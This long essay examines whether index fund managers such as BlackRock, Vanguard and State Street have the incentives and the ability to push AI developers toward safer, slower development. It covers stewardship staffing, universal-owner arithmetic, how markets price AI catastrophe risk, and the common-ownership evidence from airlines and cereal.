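If the teams had divided their time equally, each company would have received half a working day a year or less. A sensible manager spends more time on its largest holdings, so Bebchuk and Hirst also divided the time by the value of the stakes, assuming that US companies got three quarters of the time. By this estimate, BlackRock spent about three days a year for each $1 billion it held in an American company, and the other two managers spent less than two days. A later version of the estimate, reported in Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*, was similar.

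At those rates, a $3 trillion company would get the equivalent of about three full-time employees from BlackRock, two from Vanguard and one from State Street. They could read the company's filings, meet its directors and prepare for its annual meeting, but they probably couldn't also judge the safety tests of a new AI model unless they already knew the subject. The actual number of staff is likely to be lower, because thousands of smaller companies also hold votes and need some attention.

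The teams have grown since. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said in 2018 that its team would double in three years. But the value of the holdings has also grown, so larger teams don't necessarily have more time for each billion dollars.

### Reasons to side with executives

Voting takes the same work whichever way a manager votes, so thin staffing can't explain why the Big Three usually support boards. Bebchuk and Hirst's second argument is that opposing executives can harm the manager's own business, and the manager bears all of that harm but keeps only a small share of any gain. If that share is 0.5%, the figure they use, a $1 million loss to the manager would outweigh its share of any benefit to savers up to $200 million.

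Bebchuk and Hirst describe three such costs, one of which is the risk of losing retirement plan business. American companies choose which firm runs their employees' savings plans, known as 401(k) plans, and which funds the plans offer. In 2017 these plans supplied 14% of BlackRock's US client assets, 20% of Vanguard's and 17% of State Street's. The managers have separated their stewardship staff from the people who sell to companies, which should prevent favours to particular clients. Bebchuk and Hirst worry more about a voting policy that is lenient to every company, because it offends no client and researchers can't detect it by comparing clients with other companies.

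A manager also faces a legal burden if it loses the right to file on Schedule 13G. It must then use a longer form, which requires frequent reports on trades across all its funds. In 2017, BlackRock held stakes above the 5% reporting threshold in 2,454 companies and Vanguard in 1,839.

Bebchuk and Hirst think political backlash is an especially strong deterrent. They imagine that the Big Three could raise the value of all their holdings by 5% by monitoring chief executives closely and forcing out the weak ones. Executives would resist, and they could use their companies' money and the public's old suspicion of Wall Street to push for laws that limit index funds. The Big Three would therefore do better to leave executives alone, even if they knew the strategy would work.

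Bebchuk and Hirst acknowledge two forces that counter these incentives. Stewardship staff may want to do right by savers regardless, and fund managers want to look responsible. But most savers can't judge a voting record, so a manager can protect its image with a few visible gestures.

### Kahan and Rock's reply

Kahan and Rock (2020), in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance*, accept that a manager gains far less than a sole owner of the same shares would. They think this is the wrong comparison because no sole owner exists. The real owners are millions of savers, hardly any of whom would study a company's ballot. Compared with those savers and with other investors, they argue, the Big Three have some of the strongest incentives to vote carefully.

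Kahan and Rock give the example of the 2017 contest at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, where the investment firm Trian tried to put its founder, Nelson Peltz, on the board. Vanguard owned about $17 billion of the shares. A 1% rise in the share price would have brought it about $109,000 a year in extra fees, or $1.1 million over ten years. A private investor with $110 million of the shares would have gained $1.1 million from the same rise.

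Vanguard's vote was also far more likely to decide the result than that investor's. Kahan and Rock measure a voter's incentive by multiplying the chance of deciding the vote by the share of the gain the voter keeps. Over ten years, Vanguard keeps about 0.64% of the gain on its shares. An investor with a twelfth as many shares is a twelfth as likely to decide the vote and receives a twelfth of the full gain. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7%, so Vanguard had roughly the same incentive as a private investor with $1.3 billion of Procter & Gamble. By the same reasoning, its stake in a $3 trillion AI company would give it the incentive of someone who personally owned about $24 billion of the shares.

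They repeated the calculation for other large holders of Procter & Gamble, setting Vanguard's incentive at 1. BlackRock scored 1.97 because of its higher fees, and State Street scored 0.85. Fidelity, which then held far fewer shares, scored 0.10. New York State's pension fund scored 0.24, the highest among the public pension funds.

Kahan and Rock also argue that a manager can profit from a good vote without beating rival index funds, because the extra fees from a higher share price pay for the work. Procter & Gamble's shares rose 40% in the 15 months after Peltz joined the board, which added about $3.8 million a year to Vanguard's fees. Much of that rise may have had little to do with Peltz, but managers still had good reason to study his case before voting.

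Kahan and Rock also argue that a manager with shares in thousands of companies can study a question such as board elections once and use the answer everywhere. They conclude that the Big Three are well placed to decide contests in which both sides present their evidence, and to set standards for the whole market. They agree with the critics that index managers are badly placed to find out what is wrong at a particular company.

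On this account, the Big Three could study a rule about board committees for AI safety once and apply it to every developer. To judge whether a company should release a particular model, they would need someone else to investigate and bring them the case, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon.

### Competition with active funds

*The New Titans of Wall Street* (Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) argues that index managers have a reason to improve the companies they hold, because savers can leave an index fund even though the fund can't leave its companies. Savers compare index funds with active funds as well as with each other, and an active fund can beat the index by selling or avoiding badly run companies. If an index manager improves those companies, active funds gain less by avoiding them, and fewer savers leave the index fund. The paper adds that the largest managers can afford this work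 because they spread its cost over so many holdings. Fisch and colleagues expect the Big Three to concentrate on reforms that apply across the market and leave the operations of single companies alone.

Both other pairs of authors reject the argument about active funds. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that even if every company were perfectly governed, some would perform much better than others, so some active funds would always beat the index. A fund that bought a lot of Amazon shares before they soared would have beaten the index however well Amazon was governed.

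Kahan and Rock, who otherwise defend index funds, point out that when a company improves, an index fund's relative performance rises only if active funds hold less of that company. They doubt that stewardship teams know which companies those are. Research on savers' behaviour suggests that new money mostly goes to the top fifth of funds by performance, and an index fund will almost never be among them.

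An index fund manager that makes an AI company more valuable can help its active rivals more than itself. At the end of 2017, Facebook, now Meta, made up 7.2% of Fidelity's Contrafund, the largest active fund, and 1.8% of Vanguard's S&P 500 fund. If Vanguard had made Facebook more valuable, the Contrafund's return would have risen four times as much as that of Vanguard's own fund. The holdings have changed since then, but index managers still can't control whether their active rivals own more or less of a company than they do.

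### Which side does the record support?

The evidence on staffing and initiative favours Bebchuk and Hirst. They found that the Big Three had not submitted a single shareholder proposal in a decade, even at companies that lacked the governance rules the managers say they support. Sending a standard proposal to hundreds of companies would have cost little. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, published in the Columbia Law Review in 2019, adds that the managers mainly check whether a company departs from general principles and give little attention to other matters that affect savers. Harvard Magazine reported Bebchuk and Hirst's finding that, between 2012 and 2018, the Big Three opposed executives' pay less than half as often as the largest active managers did.

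Kahan and Rock are right that the incentive to cast an informed vote is substantial at the largest companies. The campaign for women on boards also fits their view, shared by Fisch and colleagues, that index managers do best with a simple rule for the whole market. But their measure of this incentive doesn't predict who will challenge a board. State Street ranks last of the Big Three on it, yet was the readiest of them to support environmental and social proposals in 2025. Northern Trust, whose incentive in the Procter & Gamble example is a quarter of Vanguard's, supported a larger share of social proposals than any of the three. The measure shows how much a manager gains by studying a vote, and a manager that studies a proposal may still reject it.

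Low fees don't explain the changes over time either. They were already low in 2021, when BlackRock was far more willing to support such proposals, and its stakes have not shrunk since. The backlash that Bebchuk and Hirst described probably explains at least the later part of the fall in its support. Fund managers' fear of offending somebody is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to confronting AI companies than the cost of the work.

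### The managers' own business in AI

BlackRock has the clearest conflict of interest. In September 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to raise $30 billion for data centres and the power plants that supply them. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025. That October the partnership and other investors agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which builds and runs data centres, for $40 billion. So BlackRock is in business with Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the three large AI companies where the Big Three could decide a shareholder vote.

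At a conference in September 2026, John Kelly, BlackRock's head of corporate affairs, cited an estimate that American data-centre investment could reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He called it a "generational" opportunity for the company (Bernd, 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*).

Slower AI development would reduce demand for data centres, so BlackRock's clients in these projects would lose money and BlackRock would lose fees. Managers also earn much higher fees on private investments than on index funds. A 1% annual fee on $10 billion of clients' money in data centres would earn BlackRock $100 million a year. A 1% rise in the value of a $3 trillion company would earn it at most $6 million, according to the earlier table.

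BlackRock also has active funds that own shares in developers. Anthropic named funds affiliated with BlackRock among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, more than a year before it listed. Those funds gain if Anthropic grows quickly, but owning a stake in a developer also gives an investor a reason to worry about an accident there. Kahan and Rock suggest that BlackRock's huge index holdings may also help the people who run its active funds get access to executives. A manager who values that access has a reason not to annoy the executives.

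Vanguard differs from the other two managers in that its funds own the management company, which does not aim to make a profit, and outside firms run most of its active share funds. Bebchuk and Hirst assume that Vanguard's leaders still want it to grow, so it has some reason to please employers that might choose it for their retirement plans. All three managers have the same reason to please any AI company whose plan they run or hope to run.

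These interests give BlackRock a reason to avoid confrontation, but they can't explain the Big Three's voting record. Vanguard has no data-centre business on BlackRock's scale, and it sides with boards even more often. The conflict would be more likely to matter if a proposal asked Microsoft or Nvidia to build more slowly, because supporting it would work against BlackRock's own projects.

### Pressure from clients and politicians

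In 2025 PFZW, the pension fund for Dutch health and care workers, withdrew €14.5 billion (about $17 billion) from BlackRock after deciding to give sustainability the same weight as risk and return. At equal fee rates, BlackRock would lose as much fee income from this withdrawal as from a 7% fall in the value of an 8% stake in a $3 trillion company. A single client can therefore affect a manager's income more than anything its stewardship team is likely to achieve at Microsoft.

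Texas pushed in the opposite direction with a 2021 law, Senate Bill 13, that barred public bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels. The state put BlackRock on its blacklist and kept it there until the summer of 2025.

Bernd describes an almost completely successful campaign by BlackRock to win back Texas's Republican leaders, in which it invested in data centres and the gas plants that power them. In May 2026 Fink appeared with Governor Greg Abbott at a technical college in Waco to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades. The gift was about three times what Bebchuk and Hirst estimated BlackRock spent on its stewardship team in 2017. BlackRock had other reasons for the gift, since the data centres need electricians.

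The Dutch and Texan disputes were both about climate and energy, but they suggest how a fight over AI might go. Clients like PFZW could withdraw money from a manager that ignored the dangers of AI. The Texan officials would probably object to a manager that tried to slow the AI industry, because the state now wants data centres and power plants. BlackRock serves both kinds of client, and it can offend either by taking a public position.

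## Would an owner of the whole market want risky AI development slowed?

A broad index fund owns AI developers, and it also owns the banks, shops and insurers that an AI disaster would damage. The fund could gain overall from slower AI development, even if its shares in the developers lost value, because its other holdings would be safer. Whether the fund would gain depends mostly on how much slowing down would reduce the chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure, and on whether developers outside the fund would slow down too. Critics argue that fund managers and company directors owe duties that prevent them from acting for the portfolio as a whole.

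### Owning the harm as well as the profit

The American scholars James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea of the universal owner around 2000, with large pension funds in mind. A universal owner holds a slice of the whole economy, so it also bears the harm that one of its companies causes to others. Suppose a factory saves $10 million by dumping waste that costs nearby food companies $30 million. Someone who owns only the factory is better off, but an investor with 5% of every company involved gains $0.5 million and loses $1.5 million, so it would prefer the factory to clean up.

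The law professor Madison Condon brought this idea into corporate law. Her paper *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) challenged the usual premise that all shareholders want each company to earn as much as it can. She argued that a company's outside shareholders may sometimes steer it away from maximising its own profit, and used the idea to explain why large investors had pressed fossil fuel producers to cut their emissions.

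Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, makes a narrower version of the argument in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). He starts from portfolio theory, which separates two kinds of risk. An investor can nearly eliminate the risk of one company failing by owning many others, but systematic risk hits most companies at once, so owning more of them doesn't help. Gordon wants fund managers to support shareholder initiatives that reduce systematic risk, and he names climate change, financial instability and social instability as candidates.

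Investors who own stakes in rival companies might also gain if those companies competed less, which would hurt customers. Gordon thinks his proposal avoids this problem because preventing harm to the whole economy protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders.

A severe AI disaster would count as a systematic risk, unlike a faulty AI product that hurt only its maker. *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026), from the Canadian shareholder group SHARE, makes the same distinction between risks to one company and risks to whole sectors or regions.

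### A calculation for AI

The test below is an illustration with assumed numbers, not a forecast. It uses four quantities:

- w is the share of the portfolio invested in AI companies.
- c is the fraction of their value that those companies lose by slowing down.
- L is the fraction of the whole portfolio that a disaster would destroy.
- d is the cut in the probability of that disaster, in percentage points, that slowing down achieves.

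Slowing down costs the portfolio w × c and saves it d × L on average, so it pays when:

d × L > w × c

Suppose AI companies make up 35% of the portfolio, slowing costs them 10% of their value, and the disaster would destroy everything (L = 1). Slowing then costs 3.5% of the portfolio, so it has to cut the chance of disaster by more than 3.5 percentage points to benefit the owner.

An investor who owned only AI companies should want slowing only if it cut the risk by more than 10 points, because the whole portfolio would bear the cost. Both investors should want slowing if it removed 15 points of risk, and neither should if it removed 2, so the universal-owner argument changes the answer only for cuts between 3.5 and 10 points.

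An owner who thinks the chance of such a disaster is below 3.5% can't justify slowing on these numbers, even if slowing removed the risk entirely. An owner who puts the chance at 20% needs slowing to remove a little over a sixth of the risk. A delay that only postpones the danger removes much less, so the case for slowing depends on developers using the extra time to make their systems safer.

The simple version leaves out the other companies in the portfolio, which hope to earn more by using AI and would wait longer for those gains. If slowing costs them a fraction g of their value, the portfolio loses a further (1 − w) × g. With w at 35%, every 1% they lose raises the required cut by 0.65 points. Companies that expect AI to take their customers would gain from a delay, which lowers g and could make it negative.

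Developers outside the portfolio also matter. An American index fund can't buy shares in unlisted developers such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. If they carry on, only a fraction s of the hoped-for risk reduction remains. The full condition is:

s × d × L > w × c + (1 − w) × g

The table keeps w at 35% and c at 10%.

| Assumption | Cut in the chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|
| Disaster destroys the whole portfolio; no other effects | 3.5 points |
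| Disaster destroys half the portfolio | 7 points |
| Disaster destroys a fifth of the portfolio | 17.5 points |
| Whole portfolio; other companies gain 2% from slower AI | 2.2 points |
| Whole portfolio; other companies lose 5% from slower AI | 6.75 points |
| Whole portfolio; outside developers undo half the benefit | 7 points |
| Whole portfolio; other companies lose 5% and outside developers undo half the benefit | 13.5 points |

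The required cut quadruples between the first row and the last, although each change is modest. If a less careful developer took the lead, slowing could even raise the chance of disaster, and then it would never be worthwhile. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the prospect of American companies slowing down while China doesn't the hardest dilemma, according to reporter.gr's *Wall Street* (2026). A universal owner that accepted this argument would therefore have more reason to support rules that bind every developer than to demand restraint from one company.

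### What a slowdown might cost

The stock market's reaction on Monday 14 September 2026 gave some evidence of what a slowdown might cost investors. Over the weekend, Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. Nvidia fell 3.4% that Monday and the S&P 500 fell about 0.5%, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (The Standard, 2026) reported that an index of chip companies fell 5.9%, but 1.3 companies in the S&P 500 rose for every one that fell.

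Software companies that investors had thought vulnerable to AI recovered, with Adobe up 5.3% and Autodesk up 7.8%. Companies like these gain from a delay.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.8%. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of lower spending. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told reporters that cutting investment would slow profits but probably leave companies with more cash, which could raise their valuations. If he is right, a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI equipment much more than those that buy it.

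The fall in the index gives a rough idea of the total cost. If the calls caused the whole fall and raised the chance of a real slowdown by 10 percentage points, investors expected a real slowdown to take 4.8% off the index. If they raised it by only 5 points, the implied loss is 9.6%. Neither figure is reliable. Oil prices and bond yields also moved that day, and Donald Trump publicly dismissed the need for guardrails. Even if the calls caused the whole fall, it would combine the cost of slower AI with any benefit investors saw in greater safety and any new fear the warnings caused.

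Share prices also don't show the full cost of a slowdown to an owner that holds bonds. The Tribune's *Global AI stocks decline as top industry leaders urge for deceleration* pointed out that developers would still owe rent, debt payments and power bills on data centres already under construction. If demand for computing fell short, some lenders might not be repaid.

### Do markets price a catastrophe?

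The probabilities in the calculation are harder to estimate than the costs, and investors disagree sharply about them. Michael Burry, the fund manager known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, dismissed the September warnings as "hype and puffery", according to Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets*.

Economists have looked to interest rates for investors' collective estimate of the prospects for transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) showed that in standard theory, both a boom from safe AI and a risk of extinction from unsafe AI have this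 effect. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that investors either didn't expect transformative AI within that time or were badly underestimating it.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. The theory predicts that yields should rise instead if faster progress brings either a boom or extinction closer.

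An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), suggested that each release may have led investors to expect less growth, to think extinction less likely, or both. The data can't separate these explanations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields moved in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed ones, which makes the results harder to interpret.

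Bond yields have since risen sharply. The 10-year US yield briefly reached 5% on 14 September 2026, up from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February. Choe attributes the rise to oil, inflation and government debt, so the rise is poor evidence that investors now expect transformative AI.

A high share price for an AI company could reflect optimism about AI or fear of it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models AI shares as insurance against AI. In the model, people who fear that AI will take their income buy shares in its developers, which pushes up the price. Extinction risk partly cancels this effect, because the futures in which AI produces enormous growth are also the most dangerous.

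Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so even investors who worry about extinction have little reason to trade on it. A fund manager that wants to justify a vote for slower development would have to defend its own estimate of the danger, because it can't cite one from the market.

### Conflicts between funds

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, tested the universal-owner idea on climate change and found it weak. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, gives three reasons, where "portfolio primacy" means running companies for the benefit of investors' whole portfolios:

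- Most companies, including most carbon emitters, are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds have little influence over them.
- Index funds bear only a fraction of the harm that climate change does to society, so they gain little from ambitious action.
- One manager runs dozens of index funds whose interests in climate policy conflict.

The first objection is even stronger for AI. OpenAI is private, founders outvote everyone else at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. The second objection is weaker for the worst AI disasters, which would also destroy the portfolio, but it holds for lesser ones. An AI system that helped a government repress its citizens might do enormous harm without lowering share prices.

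The third objection also depends on the size of the disaster. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, argue that any serious effort to cut emissions will create winners and losers among companies, with oil producers likely to suffer most. A manager that supports such an effort helps some clients at the expense of others. Kahan and Rock conclude that strategies with such large trade-offs are unlikely to significantly affect climate change.

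The Big Three all run technology funds beside their broad ones. Suppose AI companies make up 90% of a technology fund, and slowing them cuts the chance of total disaster by 5 points but lowers their value by the same 10% as before. Savers in the technology fund then lose 9% from the slowdown and gain 5% on average from the lower risk, while savers in the broad fund lose 3.5% and gain 5%. The manager can't serve both groups with a single voting policy, though it could vote each fund's shares differently. If slowing cut the risk by 10 points, both groups would gain overall and the conflict would disappear. Climate policy is different, because an oil fund loses heavily even when the policy is very successful.

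### Directors who answer to one company

Even if the fund managers agreed, the directors of an AI company would have to carry out the slowdown. In 2024 a Delaware court rejected a claim by a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, who argued that Meta's directors should protect diversified investors from harm Meta did to their other holdings. Delaware's rules matter because many large American companies are incorporated there.

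CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) reads the decision as leaving directors free to do voluntarily what the court would not compel. Directors have wide discretion over strategy and may consider what their diversified shareholders want if shareholders accept this. The court also sketched ways for a company to make such a duty binding on its managers. But a company would have to choose to adopt one, and the founders at Alphabet and Meta could vote it down.

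Tallarita is less hopeful in *Fiduciary Deadlock*. He imagines ExxonMobil cutting its emissions to benefit investors' portfolios and finds conflicts at three levels: between fund managers and savers, between executives and shareholders, and between controlling and minority shareholders. He thinks the only way out is to abandon the central idea of portfolio primacy. Gordon (2023), replying to Kahan and Rock, asks why directors may follow a controlling shareholder's wishes but not those of fully diversified shareholders.

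The deadlock is less severe if a slowdown protects the company itself. In the illustration, slowing would benefit the AI companies' own shareholders if it cut the danger by more than 10 points. Directors who believed the danger was that large wouldn't need the universal-owner argument. But one developer slowing alone would reduce the danger by much less than all of them slowing together.

### Savers' lives and savers' money

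The calculation treats human extinction as a 100% loss on an investment. For a saver with $100,000 in the broad fund, slowing costs $3,500, and cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $1,000. Most people would pay far more than $1,000 to raise their own and their children's chance of survival by one point.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much consumption a planner acting for society would give up to avoid the risk of extinction. In one version, the planner would give up a substantial share even though the risk, which grows over time, stays seemingly negligible. This is particularly true if AI brings fast growth and the planner cares a lot about the future. Faster growth makes the planner more cautious because extinction would destroy more.

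Savers might therefore want slower development in many cases where it would lower their expected returns. A fund manager can't simply act on that wish, because savers hired it to earn a return. Savers also disagree with each other, and some would accept a higher risk for better medicine or a richer old age. People with no savings would face the same disaster but have no say in how the funds vote.

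### Who has made the argument about AI?

Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation and co-founder of the data company Novata, argues that taking more risk can be rational for a single company or country that wants to get ahead. But for institutions that own much of the world economy, he writes in a 2026 article published in the Irish Examiner as *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, "a calamitous failure anywhere leads to loss everywhere".

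Friedman wants sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments to form a "capital compact". Such institutions together manage more than $75 trillion. Companies would have to meet AI oversight standards to get the members' money, and the riskiest would undergo independent safety audits. The members would also apply the requirements to the asset managers they hire, and would send a neutral non-profit body data on their exposure.

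He calls the danger quantifiable but doesn't estimate it. The threat to withhold money also has limited reach, because an index fund has to hold whatever is in its index, and buying existing shares gives a company no new cash. The compact could do more in private funding rounds, or by making BlackRock or State Street fear losing a large client.

One of Friedman's precedents is the Sullivan Principles, which set labour standards for American companies in apartheid South Africa. Leon Sullivan renounced them after ten years and called for companies to leave the country.

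Some investors have taken up parts of the argument. The pension fund Railpen calls the problems of AI system-wide and says that improving its own approach won't bring the change universal owners need. It worked with a consultancy on a framework that other investors can use to assess how companies manage AI risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on 60 interviews, and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. It found that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to what investors could do.

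Older work on system-wide risk focuses on dangers other than AI. The 2025 guide from ICCR, an American coalition of faith-based and other investors, opens with climate change, income inequality and unequal healthcare. Britain's financial regulator gave climate, biodiversity, inequality and drug-resistant infections as examples, according to Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*.

A campaign would also need a leader. Coffee argues in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* that diversified investors may want campaigns against systematic risk but hesitate to lead them, and that hedge funds are badly suited to doing so. In its campaign at Exxon, Engine No. 1 could tell shareholders that its plan would raise the value of their shares. An activist that bought Nvidia shares and then persuaded the company to sell fewer chips would probably lose money on the shares, so diversified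 investors would have to pay it to run the campaign.

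## Does common ownership weaken competition, and could it slow an AI race?

An investor who owns shares in two rival companies gains little when one takes business from the other. Economists call this common ownership, and some think it makes companies compete less. In AI, that might mean a slower and more careful race. The evidence from other industries is disputed. The theory also fits AI badly, because most leading developers answer to founders or trusts, and the Big Three own little or nothing of several of them.

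### The weight on a rival's profit

Economists usually assume that a company maximises its own profit. Julio Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial Transactions Costs and Industrial Performance*, assumed instead that managers serve their shareholders, whose returns include profits from the other companies they own. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, put this idea in the form that researchers still use. A company acts as if it were maximising:

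own profit + κ × rival's profit

The profit weight κ (kappa) is the value that the company's managers place on a dollar of the rival's profit, relative to a dollar of their own. At κ = 0 the two companies compete fully, and at κ = 1 they behave as if they had merged. For company F and its rival G:

κ = Σ (influence in F × stake in G) / Σ (influence in F × stake in F)

Each sum runs over all of F's shareholders. A stake is the fraction of a company that a shareholder owns, and influence is how much F's managers care about that shareholder's returns. Nobody can observe influence, so most studies set it equal to the stake.

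Suppose an index fund owns 10% of F and 10% of G. A founder owns another 10% of F and nothing in G, and everyone else holds too few shares for managers to notice. F's weight on G is (10 × 10) / (10 × 10 + 10 × 10) = 0.5. If the founder owned 20% of F, the weight would fall to 100 / 500 = 0.2. G has no founder, so its weight on F is 1. The two weights can therefore differ even though the index fund owns the same share of each company.

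G's weight would still be 1 if the fund owned only 1% of each company. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson point out in *Common Ownership in America* that, under the theory, an arbitrarily small common stake can produce monopoly behaviour as long as all the other holders are tiny and undiversified.

For Microsoft's weight on Amazon, the Big Three's stakes at the end of 2025 give:

(9.7 × 7.9 + 8.0 × 6.9 + 4.0 × 3.6) / (9.7² + 8.0² + 4.0²) = 146 / 174 = 0.84

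Amazon's weight on Microsoft has the same numerator, but its denominator includes the 8.9% held by Amazon's insiders, mainly Jeff Bezos, which lowers the weight to 0.72. The table repeats the calculation for Meta, where counting votes instead of shares makes a large difference.

| Whose weight on which rival | Influence = shares owned | Influence = votes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Amazon | 0.84 | 0.84 |
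| Microsoft on Meta | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Amazon on Microsoft | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Amazon on Meta | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Meta on Microsoft | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Meta on Amazon | 0.40 | 0.06 |

These figures are rough because they leave out every large investor except the Big Three and the founders. They also change with the founders' stakes. *Common Ownership Around the World* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) gives Bezos 15.5% of Amazon in 2019. With that stake and the same Big Three holdings, Amazon's weight on Microsoft would be only 0.40.

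Kenneth Khoo, of the National University of Singapore's law faculty, made the same comparison using the founders' stakes and votes that companies disclose in their proxy statements. Khoo (2026), in *Discussion*, found that Meta's weight on Amazon was 0.301 when influence followed shares and 0.047 when it followed votes. Amazon's weight on Meta was 0.443 either way. The funds that own Meta also own its rivals, but Mark Zuckerberg has most of Meta's votes and no comparable stake in those rivals.

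Even a weight of 0.05 may be too high for Meta. Zuckerberg wins every vote, so a manager who considered only the controlling shareholder would place no weight on Amazon. Khoo also simulated a founder with 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. The weight ranged from 0.00 to 0.71 across five measures of influence.

### How much common ownership is there?

Backus and colleagues calculated the weights for every pair of companies in the S&P 500, excluding companies with controlling shareholders or special voting shares. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. It had reached 0.5 by 1999, when the Big Three were much smaller, so they attribute the rise mainly to the spread of index-like investing among fund managers in general. Splitting BlackRock and Vanguard into two firms each would have lowered the 2017 average only to about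 0.62. If companies had ignored both managers, it would have been about 0.46.

The Big Three matter more across the whole market. The 2026 version of *Common Ownership Around the World* puts the average weight among 4,233 listed US companies at 0.158 in 2019, and the Big Three account for 0.135 of it. Among the largest third of companies, the average is 0.52. Smaller companies probably have few other investors who also own their rivals. The average is almost the same within industries (0.159) as between them (0.158), as one would expect if funds own rivals only because they own everything.

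Both studies leave out Alphabet and Meta because of their dual-class shares. Khoo put 30 dual-class companies back into the S&P 500 data for 2017. When he measured influence by votes, their average weight on other companies fell from 0.444 to 0.217, while other companies' weight on them stayed at 0.531. Amel-Zadeh, Kasperk and Schmalz (2022), in *Mavericks, Universal, and Common Owners*, found that up to a fifth of America's largest companies had an insider or a non-financial investor as their largest shareholder between 2003 and 2020, so studies that count only financial institutions overstate common ownership.

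Assuming that a shareholder's influence equals its stake is also crude. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), the size of the largest holder's stake explains only about half of the differences in voting power between companies. Including the concentration of the other large holders raises that to 84%.

Backus and colleagues then modeled a market of eight identical companies that act on these weights. In the model, prices rise from 21% above cost in 1980 to 56% above cost in 2017. Actual markups rose by a similar amount over those years, from 21% to 61%, but they climbed substantially in the 1980s, whereas most of the model's rise comes after 2010.

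The theory also predicts that when κ is above 1, a company values a dollar of a rival's profit more than a dollar of its own and would hand over profits if it could. By 2017, κ was above 1 for more than a tenth of the pairs. Backus and colleagues think the prediction is implausible and suspect that much of the owners' interest in rivals' profits doesn't influence managers.

### Airline fares and breakfast cereal

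The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. Airlines compete route by route, so a researcher can compare fares on many small markets with different competitors. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, measured competition on each route with a modified concentration index:

index = Σ (market share)² + Σ κ × (F's market share) × (G's market share)

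The first sum is the usual measure, and the other adds a term for the weight each airline places on each rival. If two airlines split a route equally, the usual measure is 0.5. If each also places a weight of 0.5 on the other, the index rises to 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and the 1.0 of a monopoly.

Azar and colleagues found that fares on a route rose when the added term rose, and they estimated that fares were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. The added concentration was ten times the increase that US authorities presume likely to enhance market power. Because investors might have bought airlines whose fares were about to rise anyway, the researchers also looked only at the changes caused by BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009, which combined two managers' airline stakes for reasons that had little to do with any route. Fares still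 rose more where that purchase had increased common ownership.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) rejected this result in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The added term multiplies κ by market shares, and they found that its link with fares came from the market shares, not from ownership or influence. The result also depended on how researchers treated investors' holdings while an airline was bankrupt. Schmalz and Tecu dispute the "placebo" tests behind these conclusions.

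The index itself is a good reason for caution. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) explain in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* that it tracks markups only if companies compete by choosing how much to produce. If companies compete by setting prices, comparing prices with the index can show an apparent positive or negative effect where common ownership has none. Backus and his coauthors also note that a 2017 study of retail banking by Gramlich and Grundl found no strong direct link between profit weights and prices.

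Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal, a market with a few large manufacturers and detailed data on prices and sales. They calculated the prices companies would set if they cared only about their own profits, and the prices they would set if they also gave rivals' profits the weight that common ownership implies. The second set of prices was much higher, but the data fitted companies that cared only about their own profits. This is stronger evidence than the airline correlation because it tests the theory's prediction directly, though it covers only one product.

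*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* reexamined airline fares and found that they rose with common ownership among airlines but fell with common ownership between airlines and companies in other industries. Common ownership by the Big Three was associated with lower fares, and common ownership by other investors with higher ones. An investor that owns shares across the whole economy also owns companies that buy airline tickets, so higher fares cost it money on those holdings.

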